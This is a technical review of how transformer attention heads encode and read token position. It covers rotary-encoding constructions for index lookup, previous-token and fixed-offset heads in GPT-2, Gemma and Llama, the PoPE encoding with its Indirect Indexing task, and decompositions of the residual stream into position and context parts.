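The key matrix maps every token to the same vector $v$ of length 1, which makes the head positional. RoPE then turns the key in place $i$ by $i\theta$. It will also turn the number's query by $(n+1)\theta$, so the query matrix compensates in advance by setting the query for $p$ to $v$ turned back by $(n+1-p)\theta$. After both turns the query stands at an angle of $p\theta$ from $v$, exactly where RoPE has put the key of place $p$. The score of place $i$ is

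$$\cos\big((p-i)\,\theta\big),$$

which peaks at 1 where the rotations cancel, at $i = p$. The head then copies the identity of the token there. Urrutia and colleagues write $v$ as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, whose squared length is one half, so their scores are actually half this cosine. A longer $v$ corrects that.

They choose $\theta = \pi/n$, which is 22.5 degrees for a list of eight. Take

*fig apple plum pear lime kiwi mango date*

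followed by the number 3. RoPE turns the keys to 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° and so on up to 180° for *date*. The number is in ninth place, so RoPE will turn its query by 202.5°. The query matrix has already turned it back by six steps, or 135°, which leaves it at 67.5°, in line with *plum*.

Neighbouring places score almost as high, because $\cos 22.5° = 0.92$. Training can sharpen the head's attention by lengthening the query and key vectors, which multiplies all scores by a constant $\beta$. The table shows the resulting weights on the eight fruit, leaving out the weight on the number itself.

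| Place | Token | Score | Weight, $\beta=1$ | Weight, $\beta=10$ | Weight, $\beta=38$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fig | 0.71 | 13.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| 2 | apple | 0.92 | 16.8% | 22.9% | 5.0% |
| 3 | **plum** | 1.00 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 90.0% |
| 4 | pear | 0.92 | 16.8% | 22.9% | 5.0% |
| 5 | lime | 0.71 | 13.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| 6 | kiwi | 0.38 | 9.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 7 | mango | 0.00 | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
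| 8 | date | −0.38 | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With $\beta = 1$, *plum* leads by just over one percentage point. That is enough when all eight tokens differ, since the model outputs the token with the most weight. But if places 2 and 4 held the same fruit, that fruit would have a combined weight of 34%, and the model would output it instead. To be right on every list, the head must give the requested place more than half the weight, which requires a $\beta$ of about 10.5.

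Longer lists need a much larger scale $\beta$. The gap between neighbours is $1 - \cos\theta$, or roughly $\theta^2/2$, so with $\theta = \pi/n$ it shrinks with the square of the length. At 1,000 tokens, the rotary head needs a $\beta$ of about 364,000 to put three quarters of the weight on the right place. The logarithmic-width construction needs a scale of just over 16 for the same result, but it uses hundreds of dimensions, while the rotary head uses two.

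### Limits on the angle and the length

A faster rotation separates neighbours better. At 45 degrees per place, the eight keys are spaced evenly round the circle, neighbours score 0.71, and a $\beta$ of 10 is enough to put 90% of the weight on the position named in the query.

When the rotation per place exceeds $2\pi/n$, which is 45 degrees here, the keys start to overlap. At 90 degrees, the keys of places 3 and 7 point the same way, so a request for *plum* gives *mango* an equal score, and scaling the scores cannot break the tie. At 50 degrees, *fig* and *date* are 350 degrees apart, which is nearly a full turn, so a request for the first token gives the eighth a score of 0.985. The gap between the two tokens' scores is about a fifth of the gap between neighbours at 22.5 degrees, so the faster rotation makes the task harder.

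The construction also works for only one length of list. The query matrix's only input is the number token, yet it has to turn $v$ back by $n+1-p$ steps, so $n$ has to be built into the weights. In the head for eight tokens, the query for 3 selects the token six places back. If the list grows to ten tokens, the number moves to place 11 and the same query selects place 5, which holds *lime*. The theorem therefore guarantees a suitable head for each length, but not one head that works for all lengths. A model that handles varying lengths would need an additional mechanism, such as an earlier layer that writes the length of the list into the number's residual stream.

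### Training at a single frequency

To test whether training produces such a head, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models, each with one head and one rotary frequency. Each input was a list of 32 tokens followed by a query, and the vocabulary contained 16 symbols and 32 integers. Each model trained for 100 epochs on 40,960 sequences. The researchers tried ten rotation angles per position, from zero (no positional encoding) to $2\pi/33$, which makes one full turn over the sequence. They trained separate models for index lookup and for the retrieval task in which *apple#* must return *apple#1*.

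Index lookup worked at the larger angles and failed at the small ones, while retrieval did the reverse. The models differed only in the angle, so the angle caused the difference in accuracy.

The geometry explains both failures. At an angle of $\pi/33$, the scores of neighbouring positions differ by 0.0045. At a hundredth of that angle, they differ by less than one part in a million, so the head would need ten thousand times the scale to separate them.

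Rotation interferes with retrieval. Urrutia and colleagues construct a solution that gives each symbol its own direction in the plane, so 16 symbols are 22.5 degrees apart. With no rotation, a matching symbol scores 1 at any position and the closest wrong symbol scores 0.92. With a rotation angle of $\pi/33$, the rotation totals 180 degrees over the whole sequence, eight times the spacing between symbols, so a wrong symbol at one position can easily outscore the right symbol at another.

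These experiments support the lower limit on the angle for index lookup. They do not test the upper limit, because their fastest rotation is $2\pi/n$ itself. They also use sequences of a single length, so a head trained on them can count back from the number instead of forward from the start and be right every time.

When the angle was too small for index lookup, the models were most accurate near the two ends of the list and least accurate in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position formed a U. A token in the middle competes for attention weight with close neighbors on both sides, while the first token has them on only one side. In the eight-fruit example with $\beta = 1$, the head gives the requested token 24% of the weight when it is first but only 17% when it is fourth. The proof moves the request from place $j$ to place $j+1$, which adds a competing token at distance $j$ and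 removes one at distance $n-j$. The weight on the requested token therefore falls through the first half of the list and rises again in the second.

When the angle was too large for retrieval, the U-shaped curve turned upside down, with its peak in the middle of the list. A query vector can compensate for the rotation at only one distance, and the best compromise is the distance to the middle, which makes the mismatch equal at both ends. Urrutia and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which all tokens but one are identical and $\theta = \pi/n$. In that case, the token that matches the query scores $\sin(\pi j/n)$ at position $j$, which is highest in the middle and near zero at the ends.

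They compare the U with "lost in the middle", the reported difficulty language models have using information from the middle of a long prompt. The shapes are similar, but finding a fact in a long prompt usually resembles retrieval more than index lookup, and in the small models retrieval produced the opposite shape.

The key and query vectors are better evidence that training found the constructed solution. During training on index lookup, the queries spread out by angle according to the position they specified, while the keys of all the tokens aligned in one direction, although the training objective did not require them to.

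The partial induction task requires both symbolic and positional information. A symbol such as *apple* occurs twice with different numbers, and the model must return the later pair. A purely symbolic head cannot identify which *apple* came last, and a purely positional one cannot find *apple*. Models with one frequency failed at this task, while models with two succeeded when one frequency was zero and the other was not too large. In the constructed solution, the zero frequency matches the symbol, and the other adds $\cos(\theta d)$ to the score of a token $d$ places back. This term must vary slowly enough that a nearby wrong symbol never scores higher than a distant right one.

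### Head scores in Gemma, Qwen and Llama

Pretrained models have hundreds of heads, each with dozens of frequencies. To classify them, Urrutia and colleagues gave the models 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's colour. They then swapped pairs of statements and compared the attention on the two positions before and after each swap.

Suppose a head puts weights of 0.8 and 0.1 on two statements, which are then swapped. The head's positional score is the cosine similarity between its new weights and the original pair (0.8, 0.1), and its symbolic score is the similarity between its new weights and the reversed pair (0.1, 0.8). If the weights stay in the same places, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.25. If they move with the statements, the two scores are reversed. A head that gives both statements equal weight scores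 1 on each. The final scores are averages over many swaps, and swaps between places that received very different attention count more.

In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, early layers had high positional scores and late layers had high symbolic scores. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads, as the exclusion principle would suggest. However, whether a head is labelled positional or symbolic depends on the input. Heads behaved mostly symbolically when the question was about the first statement, and gradually shifted to mostly positional behaviour as the question moved towards the last.

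A rotary head's score is a sum over frequencies, so the researchers could also rate each frequency as if it were a separate head. Low frequencies behaved symbolically and moderately high ones positionally. The highest frequencies often scored high on both measures, which by the exclusion principle means that their attention was nearly even. Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. This pattern is consistent with the results from the trained one-frequency models, but here the researchers only observed the frequencies and did not change them.

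One head in layer 12 of Gemma-2 had fairly high positional and symbolic scores. Most of its activity was in the lowest frequencies, with some spread over the intermediate ones. At one frequency where the head behaved positionally, its keys and queries were arranged much as in the small models trained on index lookup.

This resemblance shows that a pretrained head can have the geometry of the constructed solution in part of its space, but not that Gemma-2 performs index lookup that way. The prompt named a person rather than a position, so the queries had no requested number to encode. The researchers also did not ablate the head or intervene on the plane, so their contribution to the answer is unknown.

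Standard RoPE gives every head the same frequencies. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports from simplified retrieval tasks that heads with different roles need different frequency ranges and scaling factors, and makes both learnable for each head. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the angle and the scale together determine whether a head can separate neighbouring positions.

### Counting back from the number

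A head that counts back from the number does not need to know the length of the list. In their 2026 follow-up, Urrutia and colleagues construct one for the number task, in which a 2 means "go back two places". All keys are again equal to $v$, and the query for the number $m$ is $v$ turned back by $m\theta$. If the number is in place $n$, place $j$ scores

$$\cos\big((n-j-m)\,\theta\big),$$

which peaks $m$ places back for any $n$. The length has dropped out of the query vector because the question has changed. A request for the third token from the start would still need it.

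In tasks with several hops, where one number points to another, the constructed head copies letters but not numbers. Suppose the last token is a 2 that points to a 6, and the 6 points to the letter *n*. One layer copies *n* to the position of the 6, and a later layer copies it from there to the last token. The head at the last token may attend to the position of the 6 from early on, but it has no letter to copy until an earlier layer has copied *n* there.

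Urrutia and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on 17-token sequences that required one to four hops. They trained a second model on a letter task with the same structure, in which the second letter of each pair is the first letter of the next pair to visit. At the start of training, every head scored high on both measures because random weights spread attention evenly. Accuracy peaked only after the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic.

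The number model learned one-hop sequences first, then two-hop, three-hop and four-hop sequences, as one positional head after another appeared. It also used symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers. The letter model used only symbolic heads and learned all four hop counts at almost the same time, because all four depended on a head in the last layer that formed late.

The number model also used higher frequencies in its first four layers, where the average was between 0.87 and 1 radian per place, compared with 0.09 or less in every layer of the letter model. For 17 tokens, the limit for a single frequency is $2\pi/n$, or 0.37 radians. The positional heads can rotate well past this limit because each has 64 frequencies. A pair of dimensions that turns by 1 radian per place gives a token six places away almost the same score as the target, but a pair that turns by 0.75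 radians gives that token a score of −0.21, so the two pairs together distinguish it from the target.

With a single frequency, no choice of angle keeps places well separated as the list grows. The follow-up proves that the gap between the best and second-best scores is at most

$$\min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}.$$

The first term rules out slow rotations, which barely separate neighbours. The second term comes from crowding. If a circle is cut into $n$ equal arcs, two of any $n+1$ angles must fall in the same arc, and positions as many steps apart as those two get nearly the same score. At 100 tokens the gap is at most 0.002. A symbolic head with no rotation avoids this problem. With eight letters evenly spaced round the circle, its gap is 0.29 at any length.

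A large enough scale $\beta$ can make up for a small gap in scores. Urrutia and colleagues prove that, for any maximum length, some $\beta$ makes softmax attention give the same answers as attending only to the top-scoring position. But a trained model's $\beta$ is fixed, so longer inputs should hurt a positional head first.

They tested this by adding tokens at the start of the sequences, which left the distance from the last token to the answer unchanged. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, about 50 times its training length, while the number model hardly generalised. The theory predicts this ranking, but not the lengths at which the models fail. With the average angle in the letter model's second layer, a single-frequency head could confuse two letters at about 290 tokens, but the trained model handled 850.

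Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-hop versions of both tasks to three commercial language models with reasoning turned off. In the prompts, they explained the rule, gave worked examples and asked for a single-token answer. The table shows percent accuracy by the number of tokens in the list.

| Model and task | 12 | 32 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, number | 98 | 45 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4, letter | 96 | 99 | 85 | 40 |
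| GPT 5.5, number | 55 | 23 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT 5.5, letter | 87 | 96 | 66 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | 40 | 15 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter | 92 | 88 | 86 | 80 |

All three models were much worse at counting back than at matching letters once the list reached 32 tokens. The selection of models exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a model had to score at least 85% on the letter task with 16 tokens to be included, and the number task had no such requirement. Three other models were excluded this way. But GPT 5.4 did slightly better on numbers than on letters at 12 tokens, so its fall to 8% on numbers at 100 tokens is an effect of length. The researchers could not inspect these models' attention heads, and other sources of counting error would produce a similar decline, so it is unknown whether rotary near-ties cause the fall.

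## How attention reads at an offset from another token

Many heads in pretrained transformers always attend to the token at one fixed distance, most often one place back. At *plum* in *fig apple plum pear lime*, a previous-token head attends to *apple* and copies its identity into *plum*'s residual stream.

Later heads can search for that record. When *apple* appears again, an induction head attends to *plum*, the token whose record contains *apple*, and raises the probability that *plum* comes next. The same two steps answer the query "one after *apple*".

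### Previous-token heads in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads and a learned table of 1,024 position vectors. In 69 of the 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than the token at any other distance. Most of these heads are imprecise. Head 3.3 (head 3 of layer 3, both counted from zero) gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined, while head 4.11 gives it about a hundred times as much as all the others combined.

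With a table of position vectors, a head could in principle use the vector for position 3 to compute the vector for position 2, then attend to the token with that vector. To test this, researchers replaced the table's entries with averages over groups of 5, 10 or 20 neighbouring positions. GPT-2's output hardly changed until the groups reached 50 to 100 positions. With groups of ten, the main previous-token heads still attended to the right token, although all ten tokens in a group had the same position vector.

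GPT-2 can also get positional information from the causal mask, through heads that spread their attention evenly over earlier tokens. To measure this, researchers gave GPT-2 one word repeated 1,024 times, so that only position could distinguish the tokens' vectors. By layer 2, the vectors traced a different helix from the one in the original position embedding table, though it lay in nearly the same directions.

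Early previous-token heads such as 2.2 appear to use this helix in three steps:

1. The query points along the helix instead of at a particular place on it, so among nearby tokens the score rises with position.
2. The mask removes all later tokens, which leaves the current token and the previous one as the highest scorers.
3. The head lowers the score of any token that matches the current one. This rules out the current token, and the previous token wins.

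A query separates neighbouring positions much better when it points along the curve they lie on than when it points at the target. On a circle with neighbouring positions 0.1 radians apart, a query pointing at one position scores the next only 0.005 lower. A query at a right angle to the first, pointing along the circle, gives the two positions scores that differ by 0.1, twenty times as much.

The third step should fail when a word occurs twice in a row, because the head then lowers the scores of both copies. Head 4.11 does have trouble with repeated tokens. It seems to combine the signals of at least six earlier heads, and its own scores peak at the previous token, unlike those of the earlier heads. Averaging the layer's position information in groups of ten badly damaged head 2.2 but barely affected head 4.11.

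In another test, the researchers stopped every fifth token from attending to the token before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted 4.11's attention even though the position table was intact, which shows that 4.11 depends on attention in earlier layers. However, the test blocked both the early previous-token heads and the heads that spread their attention evenly, so it does not show how much each group contributes.

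The researchers also changed what head 4.11 copied. They used a prompt for which GPT-2 gave *turtle* a 99% probability of coming next. They redirected the head so that it recorded at *pirate*, instead of at *turtle*, that the previous token was *ninja*, and they doubled its output. GPT-2 then gave *pirate* 65% and *turtle* 26%. Without the doubling, the prediction barely changed, perhaps because the early heads supply the same information.

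Most of this evidence consists of attention patterns on a few prompts. It also comes from models with an older design. Current models mostly use rotary encoding, which gives a head a more direct way to read the previous token.

### Sharp offsets from fast rotation

Barbero and colleagues prove that a single head with no positional encoding cannot attend reliably to the previous token. Their counterexample is a start marker followed by the same token twice. In the first layer the two copies have identical keys, so they get equal scores, and neither can receive more than half the weight. The proof covers one head in isolation, but several layers together can recover order from the mask, as they do in GPT-2.

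A rotary head can solve the problem in a single layer, much as the head described above counts back from a number. Here the distance is the same for every token, so every query is the same vector $\psi$ and every key is $\psi$ turned forward by one position's rotation. With one rotary frequency $\theta$, the score of place $j$ from place $i$ is

$$\lVert\psi\rVert^2 \cos\big((i-1-j)\,\theta\big),$$

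which is highest at $j = i-1$. Turning the keys by $r$ rotations instead of one makes the head read $r$ places back. At 1 radian per token no other place ties exactly, because no whole number of radians makes a full turn. A longer $\psi$ can therefore push the weight on the previous token as close to 1 as desired, for any fixed maximum length.

Suppose $\lVert\psi\rVert^2$ is 10 and $\theta$ is 1 radian. At *lime*, the fifth token, the head gives *pear* 98% of the weight. At the eighth token of a longer list, the target gets only 59%, because the first token, six places before the target, scores almost as high. Additional frequencies remove this near-tie, as they do in the model trained to count back from a number. Each head in Gemma 7B has 128 frequencies.

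Barbero and colleagues found heads of this kind in Gemma 7B by measuring the average length of the query and key in each pair of dimensions. In most heads, most of the length was in the slow pairs. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using the fast pairs, and both were positional. One attends to the previous token. The other attends to the current token, which seems pointless because the residual stream already carries that token forward, and the researchers suggest this may be a quirk of training. They found another such head in the last layer of Gemma, and one in Llama 3.1 8B.

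To check the construction more closely, they compared each head's scores with the highest score its queries and keys could produce if perfectly aligned after rotation. For the two current-token heads in Gemma, the scores they list for individual tokens were mostly between 70% and 91% of that maximum. The previous-token head reached only 18% to 45%, so it follows the construction less exactly. For the seven tokens listed, though, the previous token still scored at least 10 higher than the current one, which gives it at least about 22,000 times the attention weight.

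Some heads attend at fixed offsets of more than one token. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang et al., 2026) shows heads in Qwen2.5-7B that attend 0, 1 or 2 places back, and others that attend more than 500 places back. Similar heads exist in Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The heads kept their offsets when the models read random prompts, so the offsets do not come from the text.

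The queries and keys explain why. Before rotation, all the queries in such a head point in nearly the same direction, and so do all the keys. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the token vectors, which lie close to a cone and therefore share a common direction that the query and key matrices pick out. The score then reduces to

$$\sum_{l} A_l \cos\big(\theta_l\,(i-j) + \varphi_l\big),$$

where the strengths $A_l$ and phases $\varphi_l$ are almost the same for every token. Only the distance $i-j$ is left to vary, and the head attends wherever the waves add up to a peak. Fast and medium frequencies shape that peak, while slow ones contribute little. Some recurrent models get short offsets from a small convolution instead.

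### Learned positions and rotation compared

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, compared previous-token heads in seven pretrained models. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual-stream vectors of two tokens, their score before any rotation is $x_i^\top M x_j$, where $M = W_Q^\top W_K$. Li measured how strongly $M$ itself acts as a rotation, using its eigenvalues $\lambda_r$:

$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}.$$

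A symmetric matrix, which gives two tokens the same score whichever one is the query, has $D = 0$. A rotation by one radian has $D = 0.84$.

In GPT-2 and two other models with learned positions, the five strongest previous-token heads had low values of $D$ compared with other heads in the same model, with medians between the 14th and 23rd percentiles. In BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, the median was at the 26th. In the three rotary models, two from the Pythia family and Llama 3 8B, it was between the 79th and 89th. The medians for the rotary and non-rotary models do not overlap, but with only seven models, the p-value could not be lower than the 0.029 Li reports.

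The GPT-2 mechanism does not appear to carry over to rotary models. Li suggests that models with learned positions match the vectors of adjacent positions. The averaging experiment makes this unlikely for GPT-2's original position table, but in both explanations the head reads position from the residual stream, where it is stored like any other content. The head does the same job in both families of models. Li tested three GPT-2 induction heads, and for each one, the output of head 4.11 aligned better with what the induction head reads than the output of any other earlier head.

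Li also tested whether rotary heads need the rotation. The previous-token score splits into two parts,

$$\cos\big(\theta(d-1)\big) = \cos\theta\cos\theta d + \sin\theta\sin\theta d,$$

with $d$ the distance back. The cosine part is the same for a token $d$ places back and one $d$ places ahead, so only the sine part gives the head a direction. Without it, the score in this ideal case peaks at $d = 0$, the current token. Li removed the sine part from one head at a time and measured the model's loss on repeated random sequences, which it can predict only by copying.

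| Model | Head with the largest effect | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 5.2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In each model, the head with the largest effect was one of the two strongest previous-token heads. Between 92% and 99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. These included other clear previous-token heads, which may be redundant with one another.

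The trained models depend on the sine part of the score, but a model can learn without it. Li trained two-layer rotary transformers with a penalty that drove the sine part to zero. These models took about 1.4 times as many steps to learn to copy, but still developed a previous-token head. Without the sine part, a peak one place back comes with an equal peak one place ahead, but the causal mask removes the one ahead.

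### Positional preferences in scrambled text

Attention in fixed-offset heads doesn't depend on what the tokens are, and whole layers also show a positional preference that barely depends on the text. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, slid a ten-word window across eight texts and a scrambled copy of one of them. They estimated how much each word contributed to the next-word prediction through each layer. Because the window moves one word at a time, almost every word appears once in each of the ten places, which separates the effect of position from the effect of the word itself.

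The resulting profiles were nearly identical for all the texts, including the scrambled one, with average correlations above 0.99 in every layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3. If all ten words counted equally, the last two would account for 20% of the importance. They accounted for 30% to 40% in early layers, and their share rose with depth to almost 100% in the final layer. The final figure follows from the architecture, because the model computes its prediction from only the last token's vector after the last layer.

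Rahimi and colleagues describe all four models as using learned position vectors, but Phi-2 and Llama 3 use RoPE, so the pattern holds for both encodings. The pattern is an average over hundreds of words, and a strong general preference for recent words could produce high correlations even if individual predictions depend heavily on content. The method also estimates contributions from gradients without removing anything from the model. The results support a general positional preference in each layer, but they cannot identify heads that read at an exact offset.

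### How content shifts the distance

A head that treats all tokens alike can read two places back, but it cannot find *apple*. When a rotary head also responds to content, the content can change the distance at which it responds most. In the rotary score, one pair of dimensions contributes most when

$$i-j = \frac{\phi_k-\phi_q}{\theta},$$

where $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ are the directions of the query and key before rotation. The key's direction depends on the token. Take a pair that turns by 0.5 radians per place, and a query with direction 0. If *plum*'s key has direction 1 radian, *plum* scores highest two places back. If *lime*'s key has direction 2 radians, *lime* scores highest four places back. *Lime* four places back therefore ties with *plum* two places back, and this pair alone cannot tell them apart.

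The slower a pair rotates, the further a small difference between tokens' keys moves the peak. A change of 0.1 radians in a key's direction moves the peak by 0.1 tokens at 1 radian per token, but by 10 tokens at 0.01 radians per token.

Rotary models can limit this interference by using different frequencies for different parts of the task. Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker. A fast frequency detects the apostrophe one place back, while a very slow one raises the start marker's score and lowers the scores of other tokens. An apostrophe in the right place scores about 7, the start marker about 2, and the other tokens roughly 0 or less. Such a head combines content with distance, but only for one kind of token at one offset.

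### Content as magnitude, position as phase

Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, propose an encoding, PoPE, in which content cannot turn a key or query at all. RoPE takes the dimensions in pairs, and each pair has both a length and a direction that depend on content. PoPE treats each dimension $c$ separately and turns its value into a positive length with the softplus function:

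$$\mu(x) = \ln(1+e^x).$$

A value of 3 becomes 3.05, and a value of −3 becomes 0.05. The angle comes from position alone, so the score is

$$\sum_{c=1}^{d} \mu(q_{i,c})\,\mu(k_{j,c})\cos\big((i-j)\,\theta_c-\delta_c\big).$$

The offset $\delta_c$ is a learned constant that is the same for every token. If *plum* has a larger value than *lime* in some dimension, its response there is stronger, but both responses peak at the same distance. The lengths must be positive because a negative length would turn the peak into a trough.

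RoPE can represent something similar, since training could in principle give all keys the same direction and use only their lengths for content. PoPE builds in this separation of content from position. But a PoPE query cannot turn by a different angle for each number, which the rotary solution to index lookup relies on. It can change its preferred distance only by changing how it weights dimensions that have different constants $\delta_c$.

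### Indirect Indexing

To test the separation, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues devised a task called Indirect Indexing. The model receives a string of letters, one letter from it and a shift, and must return the letter at that shift from the named one. For the string

*QEOHoUbKfeSrMVNlCzXu*

with the letter *z* and a shift of −3, the answer is *N*, three places to the left of *z*. Each string has 20 to 40 letters, drawn without repetition from the 26 capitals and 26 small letters. Shifts range from 15 places left to 15 places right.

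Finding the letter a given number of places to the left or right of a named letter takes at least two steps. A model can find the named letter, work out its position, add the shift and look up the letter at that index. It can also use fixed-offset heads, which attend a set number of places back. If the target is three places to the left of *z*, one of these heads can copy the target letter to *z*'s position in advance, and a later head at the last token can then attend to *z* and retrieve the copy. If the target is three places to the right, the causal mask prevents *z* from attending to it, so a head at the target's position must instead record there that *z* is three places back. Because the shift is given after the string, a model that uses fixed-offset heads has to store this information for every possible shift while it processes the string.

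The researchers trained transformers that differed only in their positional encoding, using three random seeds for each encoding. Each model had eight layers, eight heads per layer and a width of 512, and was trained on a million examples. The table shows percent accuracy on 10,000 test examples, with the standard deviation over seeds.

| Positional encoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PoPE | 94.8 ± 2.9 |
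| RoPE on half the dimensions | 28.5 ± 6.1 |
| ALiBi on half the heads | 27.4 ± 10.8 |
| RoPE | 11.2 ± 2.5 |
| Learned position vectors | 10.1 ± 0.2 |
| Sines and cosines | 1.9 ± 0.0 |

Guessing among all 52 letters gives 1.9%, so the model with sines and cosines learned nothing useful. Guessing among the letters in the string gives about 3.5%. The RoPE model scored 11%, which is what a model would score if it could narrow the target down to nine letters and then guess.

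Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute the gap to the way RoPE mixes content with distance. The result for half-rotary models fits this explanation, since leaving half the dimensions unrotated lets a head match content without interference and raises accuracy to 28%. The mixing may well be what limits RoPE's accuracy, but ALiBi and the two absolute encodings must fail for other reasons, because they have no rotary phase for content to shift. Accuracy alone does not show which route the PoPE models took.

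The experiment does not show that RoPE makes the task impossible. Each model trained on about 6.4 million examples, including repeats, and the researchers chose a small training set partly to test how efficiently the models learn. A larger RoPE model trained on more data might learn one of the two routes, and the fixed-offset heads in Gemma and Qwen already provide part of the second route.

PoPE's advantage over RoPE was smaller on ordinary language. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained models of 124, 253 and 774 million parameters on web text, and PoPE lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.0%, 1.7% and 2.5% respectively. In the smallest model, PoPE did no better than RoPE when the researchers removed the softplus function or replaced it with a simpler one that sets negative values to zero. They did not train larger language models or test any pretrained one on Indirect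 Indexing, so their results do not show how well a large rotary model can find a named token and read at an offset from it.

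## How transformers store position alongside token identity

PoPE separates position from content only inside the attention score. In the residual stream, any positional information shares a single vector with the token's identity and whatever earlier heads have copied from the context. A later head that uses the position must extract it from that sum.

### Splitting a vector by averaging

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separated position from the rest by averaging over many texts. They recorded the residual-stream vector $h_{c,t}$ at position $t$ of text $c$, one layer at a time, and wrote it as a sum of four parts:

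$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

For $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each, the first three parts are averages:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu.$$

The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is what the vectors at position $t$ share across texts. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is what the vectors of one text share across positions, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting the overall mean and both parts. Suppose one dimension has the values 1 and 3 at the two tokens of one text, and 5 and 9 at the two tokens of another. The mean is 4.5. The position part is −1.5 at the first token and 1.5 at the second, the context part is −2.5 for the first text and 2.5 for the second, and the remainders are all 0.5 or −0.5.

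This arithmetic works on any set of vectors, so the informative results are the shape and size of the parts. In the pretrained language models that Song and Zhong examined, the position part generally traced a smooth curve, often a spiral, that stayed within roughly ten dimensions. For comparison, GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions. The table gives averages over layers for web text. Relative size compares the position part with the whole vectors after subtracting the mean, and a cosine of 0 means the position and context parts are at right angles.

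| Model | Positional encoding | Dimensions of position part | Relative size | Cosine with context part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

BLOOM and Llama 2 don't add position vectors to their tokens, but both still have a position part. It is much smaller than the one in GPT-2 or in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions.

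Song and Zhong describe the position and context parts as nearly orthogonal. This description fits GPT-2 and BERT, where the cosines between the two parts are below the roughly 0.1 expected of random vectors. It fits Llama 2 less well, because its cosine rises to 0.32 on Wikipedia text, an angle of about 72 degrees.

The context part is an average over a whole text, so it captures something like the text's topic rather than the identity of each token. Song and Zhong found that these averages cluster by document. The difference between *plum* and *pear* in the same list is mostly in the remainder, which they did not study closely. Index lookup depends on position being orthogonal to token identity, which orthogonality between position and topic does not guarantee.

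Attention scores provide more direct evidence. Write $r$ for the context part plus the remainder, and $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ as before. Leaving out the mean, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ splits into four terms:

$$\mathrm{pos}_i^\top M\,\mathrm{pos}_j + \mathrm{pos}_i^\top M\,r_j + r_i^\top M\,\mathrm{pos}_j + r_i^\top M\,r_j.$$

Song and Zhong found that the first term determines the attention pattern in GPT-2 heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, while the last term determines it in heads that attend to an identical token or to the token after an identical one. So some heads mainly use the position part of the shared vector, and others mainly use the rest.

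BLOOM's position part kept a similar shape when the input was random tokens, so the spiral does not come from the words that tend to occur at particular places. The shape does depend on the training data. Song and Zhong trained a four-layer transformer on addition problems, and its position part was jagged, with the ten lowest frequencies accounting for about half of its structure, against more than 99% in GPT-2. Neighbouring positions on a smooth curve have similar vectors. This suits language, where a word's approximate distance often matters more than its exact place. Addition requires the exact place of each digit, and index lookup requires that of each token.

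### Position without positional encoding

A model can develop a position part without any positional encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained four language models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, that differed only in their positional encoding (*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, 2022). The model without one reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned position vectors, 12.93 for sines and cosines, and 12.51 for ALiBi. According to Raschka, several recent models, including SmolLM3 and Tiny Aya, omit positional encoding in some of their layers.

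To see whether the model had recovered position by itself, Haviv and colleagues froze its weights and trained a probe on each layer's output. The probe, a two-layer network, classified each token's vector into one of 1,024 positions. They scored it by the average distance between the predicted and true positions. Always guessing the middle would give an average error of about 256 positions.

At the first layer, the probe did no better than chance on the model without position encoding. Within four layers, it could estimate position more accurately than on the ALiBi model. By the middle layers, its error was about the same as on the model with learned position vectors. The estimates were best near the start of the text and became less precise further on. A probe this powerful can do some computation of its own, but its failure at the first layer shows that it could not infer position from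 the tokens alone.

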